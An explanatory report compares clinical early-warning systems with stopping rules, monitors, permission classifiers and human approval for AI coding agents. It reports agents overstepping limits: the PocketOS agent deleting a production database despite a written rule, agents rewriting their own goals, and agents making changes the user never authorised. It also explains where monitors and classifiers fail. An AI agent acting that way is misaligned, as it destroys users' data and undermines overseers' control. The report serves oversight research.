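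The researchers suggest that triage nurses pick out the patients whom urgent care can help, which is the purpose of triage, and not simply those most likely to die. They also offer a less flattering explanation, that the nurse's category influences who goes to intensive care, which makes that category more likely to prove correct. Nurses have less influence over who dies within a day, and they did worse at predicting those deaths. Some of the deaths may have been expected, but the researchers lacked full data on prognosis and on patients' wishes about treatment. The study is therefore better evidence that nurses can match the scores than that they can beat them.

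The nurses had also taken the patients' vital signs, so they knew everything that went into the scores and could see the patients as well. Some of the recorded signs look doubtful. The median Glasgow Coma Scale score, where 15 means fully alert, was 13 for the whole group, although two-thirds of the patients were non-urgent and the median NEWS was 0. The researchers did not check the records by hand, and a wrong entry would distort a score more than a nurse's judgment.

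Experts did worse than formulas in nearly half of the older comparisons, so even a tie is a relatively good result for clinicians. One possible reason they did better here is that these formulas were poorly suited to the job, since the NEWS family was designed for wards. Another is that triage nurses see similar cases all day and soon learn how the patients fared. Bonadia and colleagues contrast such conditions with "wicked" environments. Supervising AI agents is closer to the wicked kind, so the result may not carry over.

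Whether a department should use both methods depends on whether they miss the same patients. Suppose it treats patients as high risk if the nurse calls them urgent or emergency or if they score 2 or more on NEWS. The nurses miss 9.8% of events and NEWS misses 11.4%. If the misses are independent, both methods miss only about 47 of the 4,238 patients with events, compared with the 417 the nurses missed. If NEWS misses everyone the nurses miss, adding it catches no more of these patients. Independence would also mean that the department flags more than half of the patients who have no event. Bonadia and colleagues leave the size of the overlap to future research.

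### Reading worry from the records

Before calling anyone, a worried nurse often checks the patient more frequently or in the middle of the night, adds comments to the readings, gives drugs that the doctor left to her discretion, or withholds a scheduled dose. Colleagues rarely look at the records of these actions, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, and electronic records have no equivalent of clipping a coloured sheet to the front of a paper chart.

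The CONCERN Early Warning System was built to supply one. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical model that uses how often and when nurses record vital signs, comments, notes and changes to medication, along with what the notes contain. The model gives more weight to the fact that a nurse took a patient's pulse at three in the morning than to the pulse reading itself.

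The model gives each patient a green, yellow or red icon. Rossetti and colleagues based the cut-offs on workload, so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow. On a ward of 30, that means six or seven yellow patients and usually no more than one red. When tested on past records, the model predicted deterioration about as well as the Modified Early Warning Score, but 42 hours earlier.

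Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues then tested it at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024; final paper in *Nature Medicine*, 2025). They randomly chose 37 of 74 units to show the icon on the patient list, where nurses and doctors could click on it to see the reasons. The other 37 carried on as usual. The icon did not interrupt anyone, and the hospitals left their escalation rules unchanged.

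| | With CONCERN | Usual care | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | Risk 36% lower |
| Average length of stay | 158 hours | 173 hours | 9% shorter |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | Risk 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | Risk 25% higher |

According to NEJM Clinician, this amounts to one fewer death for every 250 patients. Cardiac arrests did not clearly change. Rossetti and colleagues report an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but the hours and ratio they give come to about 9%.

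This is a very large effect for an icon that nobody had to act on, roughly twice the adjusted reduction at Kaiser Permanente, where nurses followed up every alert. Part of the raw difference comes from the random assignment of units, which put 12 intensive-care units in the usual-care group and only nine in the CONCERN group. Patients die more often in intensive care. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for this imbalance, which reduced the difference in deaths from 42% to 36%. They also adjusted for age and long-term illness, but not for how ill a patient was on the day.

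The way they counted deaths may also be a problem. The 181 and 265 include only patients for whom death was the first serious event. If a patient went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there, the analysis stopped following that patient at the transfer. Since CONCERN increased transfers, it could have moved some deaths out of the count, but even if every additional transfer had ended in death, that would explain less than half of the gap. Sepsis also ended the follow-up, and it was more common under usual care, so that part of the rule probably left out more deaths in the usual-care group.

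Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* summarises a separate analysis of 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Patients from the CONCERN wards died less often and went home sooner than those from the usual-care wards. Earlier transfers would produce this result if they saved lives, but so would transferring patients who were less ill to begin with. In CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, admires the trial but has the same doubt about early rescues: "was that rescue ever going to be needed?"

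The lower death rate in the trial as a whole suggests that at least some of the transfers were. Under MERIT's main measure, every transfer would have counted against CONCERN.

### Judgment, formula or visibility?

The CONCERN trial did not compare nurses' judgment with a score, so it doesn't show that their judgment is better than vital signs. The usual-care units had nurses too, and they presumably worried about their patients just as much.

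CONCERN could equally be read as a success for fixed scoring. Like Goldberg's models of clinicians, its model gives the same result every time it sees the same pattern of records, in this case a colour. But CONCERN is not a trigger in the full sense, because a red icon did not oblige anyone to call, examine or transfer the patient. A formula processed a signal that came from nurses' judgment, and people then decided what to do.

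In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the system works by "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team". This seems the most likely explanation, because the two groups of units differed in that visibility. But the trial can't confirm it, because any icon that drew the whole team's attention to a few patients might have helped, including one based on vital signs. To find out, researchers would need a third group of units with a vital-signs icon.

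A 2026 study by Wan and colleagues, listed by Columbia University, combined nurses' behaviour with clinical measurements and found potential value in using both. They had earlier tested CONCERN's approach on records from 208 American hospitals and found that it could predict deterioration there too. Both studies are about prediction, so they don't show whether deaths would fall at other hospitals.

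I-EWS also let nurses register their worry by adding points to the score, but deaths did not fall. The trials differ in country, patients and comparison group, so any explanation is tentative. One possible explanation is that I-EWS let nurses cancel a call that the score would have required, and the pilot suggests that they mostly adjusted scores downward. CONCERN left every existing rule in place and could only draw extra attention to a patient. I-EWS also required nurses to change the score themselves and take responsibility for the change, which some refused to do, while CONCERN detected their worry from work they were already doing.

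A drawback of this is that the model uses only what nurses record. Gleason points out that charting habits vary between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit. On a hectic shift, nurses may take the readings but enter them late, so the signal could be slowest when the ward is busiest.

Developers could try something similar with the people who supervise AI agents. Software could record when a supervisor scrolls back through the log, reruns a test or opens a file the agent has just changed, and show this to a second reviewer. But a supervisor who has stopped reading the log would leave the same record as one who has read it and found nothing wrong.

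## How are stopping rules for AI agents built, and do they fire at the right moment?

It is hard to tell whether a supervisor is still paying attention, so many developers have software apply the criterion for pausing an agent. Most of their triggers respond to one of five things: a type of action on a preset list, a spent budget, a repeated failure, a high risk score, or steps taken in the wrong order.

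### Gates on single actions

A gate stops the agent whenever it proposes an action of a listed kind, such as one that costs money, affects people outside the company, or can't be reversed. Users can write such gates in AgentSpec, the rule language with the bank-transfer example. In plain words, one of the rules that Wang and colleagues wrote for a coding agent is:

```
WHEN  the agent is about to run Python code
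IF    the code contacts a website missing from the approved list
AND   the code prints or passes on what came back
THEN  hold the code until a person has looked at it
```

Two small programs read the code and test the two conditions before anything runs. If only one holds, this rule lets the code run.

To test such rules, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they could do no harm. These 58 were all the flagged programs in four categories. In one of those categories, the code unpacked stored data in a way attackers can exploit, but the data were harmless.

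About 83% of the alarms were correct, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks the test covered, and every instruction was meant to produce something dangerous. In ordinary work, where dangerous commands are rare, a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

Gates can also block useful work. With AgentSpec, a simulated household robot completed none of the hazardous tasks in the test, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet. If the rule's writer forgot to list the sink, the robot can't pour liquid into it. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's model o1 write the robot's rules. About 96% of the alarms those rules raised were correct, but they caught only 71% of the hazards.

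A gate misses any harm that doesn't involve a listed action. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) replays recorded agent runs through three AgentSpec rules, which cover deleting files, sending data out and opening system files. The agents in those runs failed in other ways, such as drifting out of their assigned role or rewriting their own goal, which an agent can do using only permitted commands.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think Before You Act* that the agent itself should apply the rules, rather than an outside filter. Before each consequential action, their agent consults four layers of rules, from global ones down to ones for the particular situation, and then proceeds, corrects itself or escalates. This could help with commands that nobody thought to list. But they concede that a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and that hostile text can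 make it abandon a rule. A written rule against destructive commands also failed to stop the PocketOS agent.

### Budgets, repeats and sequences

A budget limits how much an agent may spend or how long it may run. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that takes a research idea through to a finished paper. The system may abandon its approach at most twice and refine an experiment at most ten times, and by default each experiment has to finish within five to ten minutes. Limits like these cap the loss from a stuck agent without anyone having to understand what it is doing. But the resources an agent has used are a poor measure of the danger it poses. No sensible budget would have run out during the nine seconds of the PocketOS deletion, and budgets also cut off slow runs that are going well.

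When a stopping rule fires also depends on whether its limit is measured in steps or in time. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) tests a monitor that counts an agent's tool steps, and notes that a limit in real time needs timestamps instead. Suppose a user's approval is valid for the agent's next five steps. If the agent then waits overnight for a long job, the approval is still valid in the morning, even though the situation may have changed.

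Repeated failures are easy to count. One trigger in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) fires when an agent makes an identical tool call three times within five actions and gets at least two errors. An agent that changes one argument each time will never set it off. Some monitors therefore track the share of recent actions that are new and fire when it drops sharply. This catches near-repeats, but it would probably also flag an agent editing a hundred similar files as instructed.

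Other triggers depend on what came before an action. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue a refund only after establishing that the order exists, the customer has returned the goods, and the amount is allowed. The refund command can look normal even when these conditions haven't been met, so a gate that checks only the command would let it through. The monitor has to keep a record of earlier steps, and its designers have to decide how long each piece of evidence stays valid. Rules like this can wrongly stop legitimate exceptions, such as a refund for a lost parcel that can't be returned.

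### Predicting trouble from past runs

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, try to predict trouble before the harmful step is next in line. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert chooses the yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. From records of past runs, the software counts how often the robot moved from each state to each other state. If state $i$ came up $n_i$ times and led to state $j$ on $n_{ij}$ of them, and $k_i$ next states are possible, the estimated probability of that move is

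$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}.$$

The added 1 keeps the estimate above zero for a move that is possible but never appears in the records. The monitor then computes $P_{\text{safe}}$, the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state from its current state, and intervenes when $P_{\text{safe}} < \theta$, where the user chooses the threshold $\theta$.

Suppose that at each step the robot has an 18% chance of switching off the stove and finishing safely, a 3% chance of leaving the stove unattended for too long, and otherwise carries on cooking. The run must eventually end one way or the other, so the chance that it ends safely is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.03), or about 86%. If $\theta$ is 0.9, the monitor intervenes now, whereas a gate would wait because the next step is 97% likely to be harmless.

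In the household tests, the monitor normally added a warning to the model's input, which the model could ignore. This reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried the method in a driving simulator, where it warned before every violation. But at the threshold that produced no false alarms, the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios. A stricter threshold extended two of those warnings to 15 and 24 seconds but risked more false alarms.

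The monitor can predict only the unsafe states that an expert has defined, and its predictions depend on the agent behaving as it did in the records. The driving models were based on just 30 runs per scenario. If a developer replaces the model inside the agent, the old counts may no longer apply.

### A frustration meter for coding agents

All these triggers require someone to specify the danger in advance. A more general approach is to add up signs of trouble as they appear, much like NEWS does for a patient, and stop the agent when the total gets too high. Modgil tested this on recorded runs of a coding agent fixing real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

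Modgil used a program called HEART, which tracks 18 emotions on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight rules adjusted these levels based on the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. The levels represent how a human developer might feel in the agent's place, and Modgil doesn't assume that the agent feels anything. Modgil compared four families of triggers and kept every threshold at its original value.

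| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Level of a score | Pause if frustration is 0.7 or higher |
| Score combined with recent events | Pause if negative emotions rise by 0.4 or more within three actions |
| Wording | Pause if the tone of the agent's written reasoning drops by 0.5 or more |
| Model as judge | Another model reads each action and decides whether to step in |

The level triggers fired on 39% to 83% of the actions, depending on the run and the trigger. In one run of 56 actions, the pause trigger fired on 41. In all five runs, frustration passed 0.7 between the 12th and the 21st action and stayed above it until the end. Someone who got that many alarms would learn when the agent had started to struggle, but not when to step in.

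The judges had the same written instructions as the human annotators. Modgil scored them with *F1*, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. If a judge flags $j$ actions, a person flags $h$, and $m$ of them match, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{j+h}.$$

Scores range from 0 for no matches to 1 for a perfect match. The paper's abstract gives about 0.17 to 0.40 for the stronger judges, but the scores in the body run from 0.09 to 0.22. The smallest judge, gpt-5.4-mini, never flagged anything.

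Even 0.22 is a poor result. In that test, Claude flagged 13 of the 56 actions as moments when the agent should step back and reflect. The annotator flagged five, and Claude's flags included two of them. A judge that flagged all 56 actions would have scored 0.16, and one that picked 13 at random would match at least two of the annotator's five about a third of the time. A single score also means little here, because Claude had scored 0.55 in an earlier test with the same settings.

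### When three people watch the same run

Poor scores might mean that the judges were bad, or that the human flags were a bad standard. Modgil had three annotators independently mark where in the 56-action run they would have the agent pause, reflect, or clarify what was confusing it. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two.

Modgil measured their agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the disagreement among annotators with what chance would produce:

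$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}.$$

Three annotators make three pairs, so 56 actions give 168 comparisons. The annotators disagreed in 46 of these, or 27.4%. If their 29 flags had been scattered at random, they would have disagreed in about 28.7%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 27.4/28.7, or 0.047 when calculated from the unrounded percentages. Perfect agreement would be 1, and Krippendorff's tentative minimum for reliable data is 0.667.

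The annotators agreed even less about what kind of intervention was needed. Alpha was 0.226 for "reflect" and below zero for "clarify". One annotator never chose "pause", and the other two chose it five times between them. One annotator first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, which is another sign that the task was hard. Modgil discarded those labels, explained that interventions should be rare, and asked for a new set.

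This result covers only one run and three people, so the true level of agreement could be quite different. The agent struggled for a long time but eventually fixed the bug, so perhaps no moment called for a pause. People who disagree about when to interrupt a struggling agent might still agree at once that it should not delete a production database. The result is a good reason to doubt any trigger that designers tuned to match one person's sense of timing, but it is much weaker evidence about triggers for recognisable dangers.

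### An instrument that could not calm down

Modgil originally attributed the constant alarms to the agents themselves. A frustrated human developer takes a break or tries a new approach, but the agents seemed never to recover. A later erratum withdraws that explanation because the instrument had two faults.

HEART was supposed to let each emotion fade over time, but the software always set the elapsed time between actions to zero, so nothing faded. None of the eight rules could lower frustration either, so it could only rise. The rules produced 221 signals in the five runs, and none lowered frustration, although the agent's text contained language that sounded like recovery on 21 of 218 steps.

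The firing rates still correctly describe what this instrument did, but they are no longer evidence about how agents behave. The annotators' disagreement is unaffected, because they never used the instrument.

Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, then tested the first fault by replaying 20 runs with the fading switched on and different gaps between actions.

| Seconds between actions | Runs in which frustration reached 0.7 | Median alarms per run |
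|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

So the same agent behaviour sets off a constant alarm or none at all, depending on how fast the agent works. A much simpler score behaved in the same way. It adds 0.15 for each action that ends in an error, can't exceed 1, and loses half its value every 150 seconds:

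$$s_i = \min\left(1,\; s_{i-1}\cdot 2^{-\Delta t/150} + 0.15\,e_i\right),$$

where $\Delta t$ is the gap in seconds and $e_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

The time between actions explains both extremes. With a gap of 60 seconds, the score keeps only 76% of its value from one action to the next. Even if every action fails, the score can't rise above 0.15 / 0.24, or about 0.62, so it never reaches 0.7. With a gap of 1.5 seconds, five errors in a row bring it to 0.7. If the score then climbs to 1, it takes 77 seconds without an error to fall below 0.7 again. That is about 50 actions, and the runs were only 25 to 59 actions long.

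Modgil timed a small, fast model on small projects and found a median gap of 1.53 seconds, well inside the range that produces constant alarms. But the second version of the paper cites later work in which stronger models in a commercial harness worked more slowly, and in the shorter sessions the score never reached its maximum. Whether a score gets stuck therefore depends on the setup, and developers can't know which problem they have unless they record the gaps.

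Counting actions instead of seconds removes the dependence on speed. Modgil tried a standard quality-control method called CUSUM, which here adds 1 for each error, subtracts 0.1 for every action, and fires when the total is at least 1. It gave identical alarms at every gap. But it fired about 26 times per run, because most of these runs had an error rate above 10%, which kept the total growing.

Triggers worked better when they fired only as the score crossed the threshold from below. Modgil's version fired when frustration rose past 0.7, could not fire again until frustration had fallen below 0.5, and produced between zero and three alarms per run. This is similar to Duke's rule that silences further pages about a patient for six hours. Firing only on a crossing reduces the number of alarms, but there's no evidence that the alarms come at better moments. Four triggers that looked for changes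 produced only two alarms on actions that at least two annotators had flagged. Both came from a trigger that fired so often that some of its alarms were bound to match.

These findings don't apply to gates or ProbGuard, because both reassess the current situation at every step and have no running total that could get stuck.

### More checkpoints or better ones

If nobody can identify the right moment to pause an agent during a run, developers can choose the moments beforehand. Liu and colleagues divide research into 23 stages, from choosing a topic to checking the citations. They compared seven schedules for human involvement on the same ten topics, and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

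| Mode | When a human steps in | Valid papers | Mean score | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Three stages before the experiment | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Three stages after the experiment | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | Six chosen stages, and when the system is uncertain | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
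| Thorough | Eight stages, at the boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions beat both full autonomy and approval of every step. The comparison with full autonomy is fairly convincing, but the advantage over approving every step, seven accepted papers against five, could easily be luck. The paper also reports the number of interventions inconsistently, with 19 for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step in the text but 6 and 23 in the results table.

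The interventions were scripted and no people took part, so approval fatigue can't explain why Step-by-Step did worse. According to the paper, modes that covered the same stage received the same guidance there. Step-by-Step should therefore have received everything CoPilot got at its six stages, plus approvals elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suggest that those approvals added noise, but it is hard to see how simply approving a stage would lower a paper's score by two points. The pauses for uncertainty may have helped CoPilot, or it may have had better luck, since one bad turn can ruin a run.

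The most useful evidence may come from a single topic, a comparison of eight methods for testing statistical models. In Full-Auto mode, all eight methods gave identical results, which made the comparison worthless. An automatic check detected this problem at the right time and issued a warning, but the warning did not require the system to stop, and the run went on to produce a paper that scored 4. In CoPilot mode, the scripted guidance included a question about whether the methods gave different results, and the paper scored 8.

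### Earning fewer approvals

AutoResearchClaw can also pause when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which it adjusts based on the researcher's past decisions. It pauses more at stages where the researcher often overrules it and less where the researcher nearly always approves. The study did not test this feature separately.

A similar idea has wide support as a policy. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers, AI developers and government institutes, worked on a consensus on AI safety from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and that developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The main argument is that nobody can approve every action in a long task, and that trying to leads to approval fatigue.

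Others want some actions to always require human approval, however good the agent's record is. After losing his database, PocketOS's founder called for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. Singapore's government framework for agents lists irreversible actions among those that should need human approval.

The worse an error would be, the longer the record has to be. An agent with a true error rate of $q$ has a $(1-q)^n$ chance of completing $n$ actions without a mistake, so a supervisor needs about $3/q$ faultless actions in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below $q$. If an error is as bad as 20 reviews, the rate has to be below 5%, which takes about 60 faultless actions to establish. For an outage like PocketOS's, which is as bad as 900 reviews, it takes about 2,700. No small company deletes 2,700 production databases, so an agent's record could never be long enough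 to justify that permission.

An agent could build a record faster on similar but safer actions, such as deletions in the staging environment. But the PocketOS agent was doing routine work in staging when it made its mistake. A record also loses much of its value once the developer replaces the model. So the case for a fixed gate is strong for the worst irreversible actions. The Singapore position may lead to the same answer, since it takes reversibility into account.

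The two positions differ more on small irreversible actions. Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails do little harm, and a gate on every irreversible action would stop an agent at each one. If a company would do up to about 20 reviews to prevent one bad email, it could reasonably let the agent send routine emails without review after the first 60 or so.

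## Do people stop an agent when they should?

Most gates hold an action only until a person answers, so a gate is of little use if the person approves everything. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people refuse a command that nobody should approve.

### One dangerous command in a long session

For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to answer an agent's permission prompts in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

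Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped the agent, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the classifier alone. In the earlier example, the watcher added a lot to the trigger because the two missed different episodes. Here the testers added little because they refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

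Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like alarm fatigue among hospital nurses. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

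Catch rates this low change when an agent should ask a person. If an error is as bad as 20 reviews, the agent should ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors only when its chance of being right is below 63%, compared with 92% for the 60% reviewer in the earlier example. If the reviewer catches only 5%, asking is never worthwhile, even when the agent is almost certainly wrong. For an outage as bad as 900 reviews, though, even the 5% reviewer is worth asking whenever the agent's chance of being right is below about 98%. These figures understate the value of asking a little, because a reflexive click takes less time than a real review.

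Anthropic also has data from real use, which are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but even a careful reviewer would approve most of them, because most commands are safe. If 2 actions in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%.

The other field comparison covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

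But users choose their own mode, and some go back to manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The experiment is much better evidence because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

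### How auto mode decides

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default on every plan.

Auto mode applies fixed rules first, starting with the user's own permission rules, but it ignores any broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. File reads and project edits then skip the classifier, and edits can do so because the user can inspect them afterwards in version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

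Anthropic explained in March 2026 that the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same material, checking the action against more than 20 block rules, then a short list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve a bad action. It also does not receive tool output, because attackers can plant instructions there. The drawback is that if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent supplies a job number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

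Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain categories of action, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and companies can add their own categories. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A session returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and one that reaches either limit probably has a real problem. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless calls, so 20 false blocks would take 5,000 harmless calls on average, though false blocks may cluster if the classifier keeps misunderstanding one task. The fallback therefore sends the hardest sessions to human reviewers, who did far worse than the classifier in the experiment.

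These reviewers might do better than the testers. Auto mode means they haven't had to answer the earlier prompts, so they should be less tired, and a string of blocks is a warning that something is wrong.

Such a warning may not last, however. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each did six tasks with a coding agent, whose code was correct, visibly broken, or wrong in a way the automatic checks missed. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but if permission prompts work the same way, a reviewer who takes over after three blocks might look closely at the first prompt or two and then go back to clicking through the rest. It may be safer to stop the run and give the log to somebody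 fresh.

### Were the testers unusually careless?

The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false-alarm rate. The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from Anthropic's March tests on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the second stage removed most of those blocks. If 2 actions in 1,000 are dangerous, as in the earlier example, rates of 89% and 0.4% mean that about three in ten blocks stop a dangerous action. That is a good ratio for such rare events, and after a false block the agent usually only has to try again.

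The second stage also let through more actions that should have been blocked. On 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the full classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who already review every action carefully.

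The number of people who review that carefully therefore matters, and the testers may not be typical. They were not working on their own code and had no database to lose, and some may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer whose company could lose real data has more reason to read the prompt.

However, developers' own accounts suggest that having more at stake doesn't make them much more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Of developers who knew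 of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% reported approving without close review, against 43% of the others. This last difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how heavily developers used agents.

These are self-reports, and approving a routine command without close review is less serious than approving a plainly dangerous one. Still, they provide no evidence that the testers were much more careless than working developers.

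How a prompt presents the action may matter more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven, more than four times the testers' rate, and still allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

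Yan's participants had an easier task because each prompt described the action in plain language, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were bad. Anthropic's testers faced one bad command in a long series of harmless ones, which is closer to what real users face. So the 13.6% probably measures how people cope with current permission prompts rather than how well they can judge an agent's actions in general.

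Current approval prompts also give people very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, while more detailed displays, such as a preview of the changes, appear mostly for file edits and plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and human review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, a prompt had appeared but did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

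Anthropic's experiment also compared only two kinds of judgment. The commands were clearly dangerous, so a fixed list of forbidden commands might have caught many of them too, but Anthropic didn't report testing one.

### When the danger depends on what the user meant

Many real mistakes involve an ordinary command that the user never authorised. For example, an agent asked to clean up old branches might delete the shared copies when the user wanted only the local ones deleted. Most of the classifier's misses on the 52 real actions were of this kind. It detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised.

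Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, tested auto mode on such cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or clearing out old files. Each request has a clear goal but leaves the exact target, the scale or the risk open. The agent made 253 changes in response, and the researchers checked each one against what the request had authorised.

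| | All 253 changes | The 160 that the classifier reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised changes missed | 81.0% | 70.3% |
| Authorised changes blocked | 19.8% | 31.9% |

The other 93 changes were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Among the changes it did review, the classifier blocked about 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so a block did not indicate whether the user had authorised the change.

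Ji and colleagues point out that their requests were deliberately ambiguous, so their result doesn't contradict the 17% that Anthropic measured on real actions. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since their test in April. In a trial with the safety company Apollo Research, such changes cut the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

Ji and colleagues did not give the same requests to human reviewers, who might also have struggled. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether an office agent had permission to make 106 changes. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 changes got no clear majority either way. Similarly, the three annotators who judged when to interrupt a coding agent couldn't agree.

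But all of these judges were outsiders, and the person who typed the request usually knows what they meant. Human review is probably most useful for clarifying what a request meant. A classifier can recognise an obviously destructive command at any hour, but only the user can say whether "old branches" included the shared ones. Developers seem to want to be consulted. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

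### From approving to interrupting

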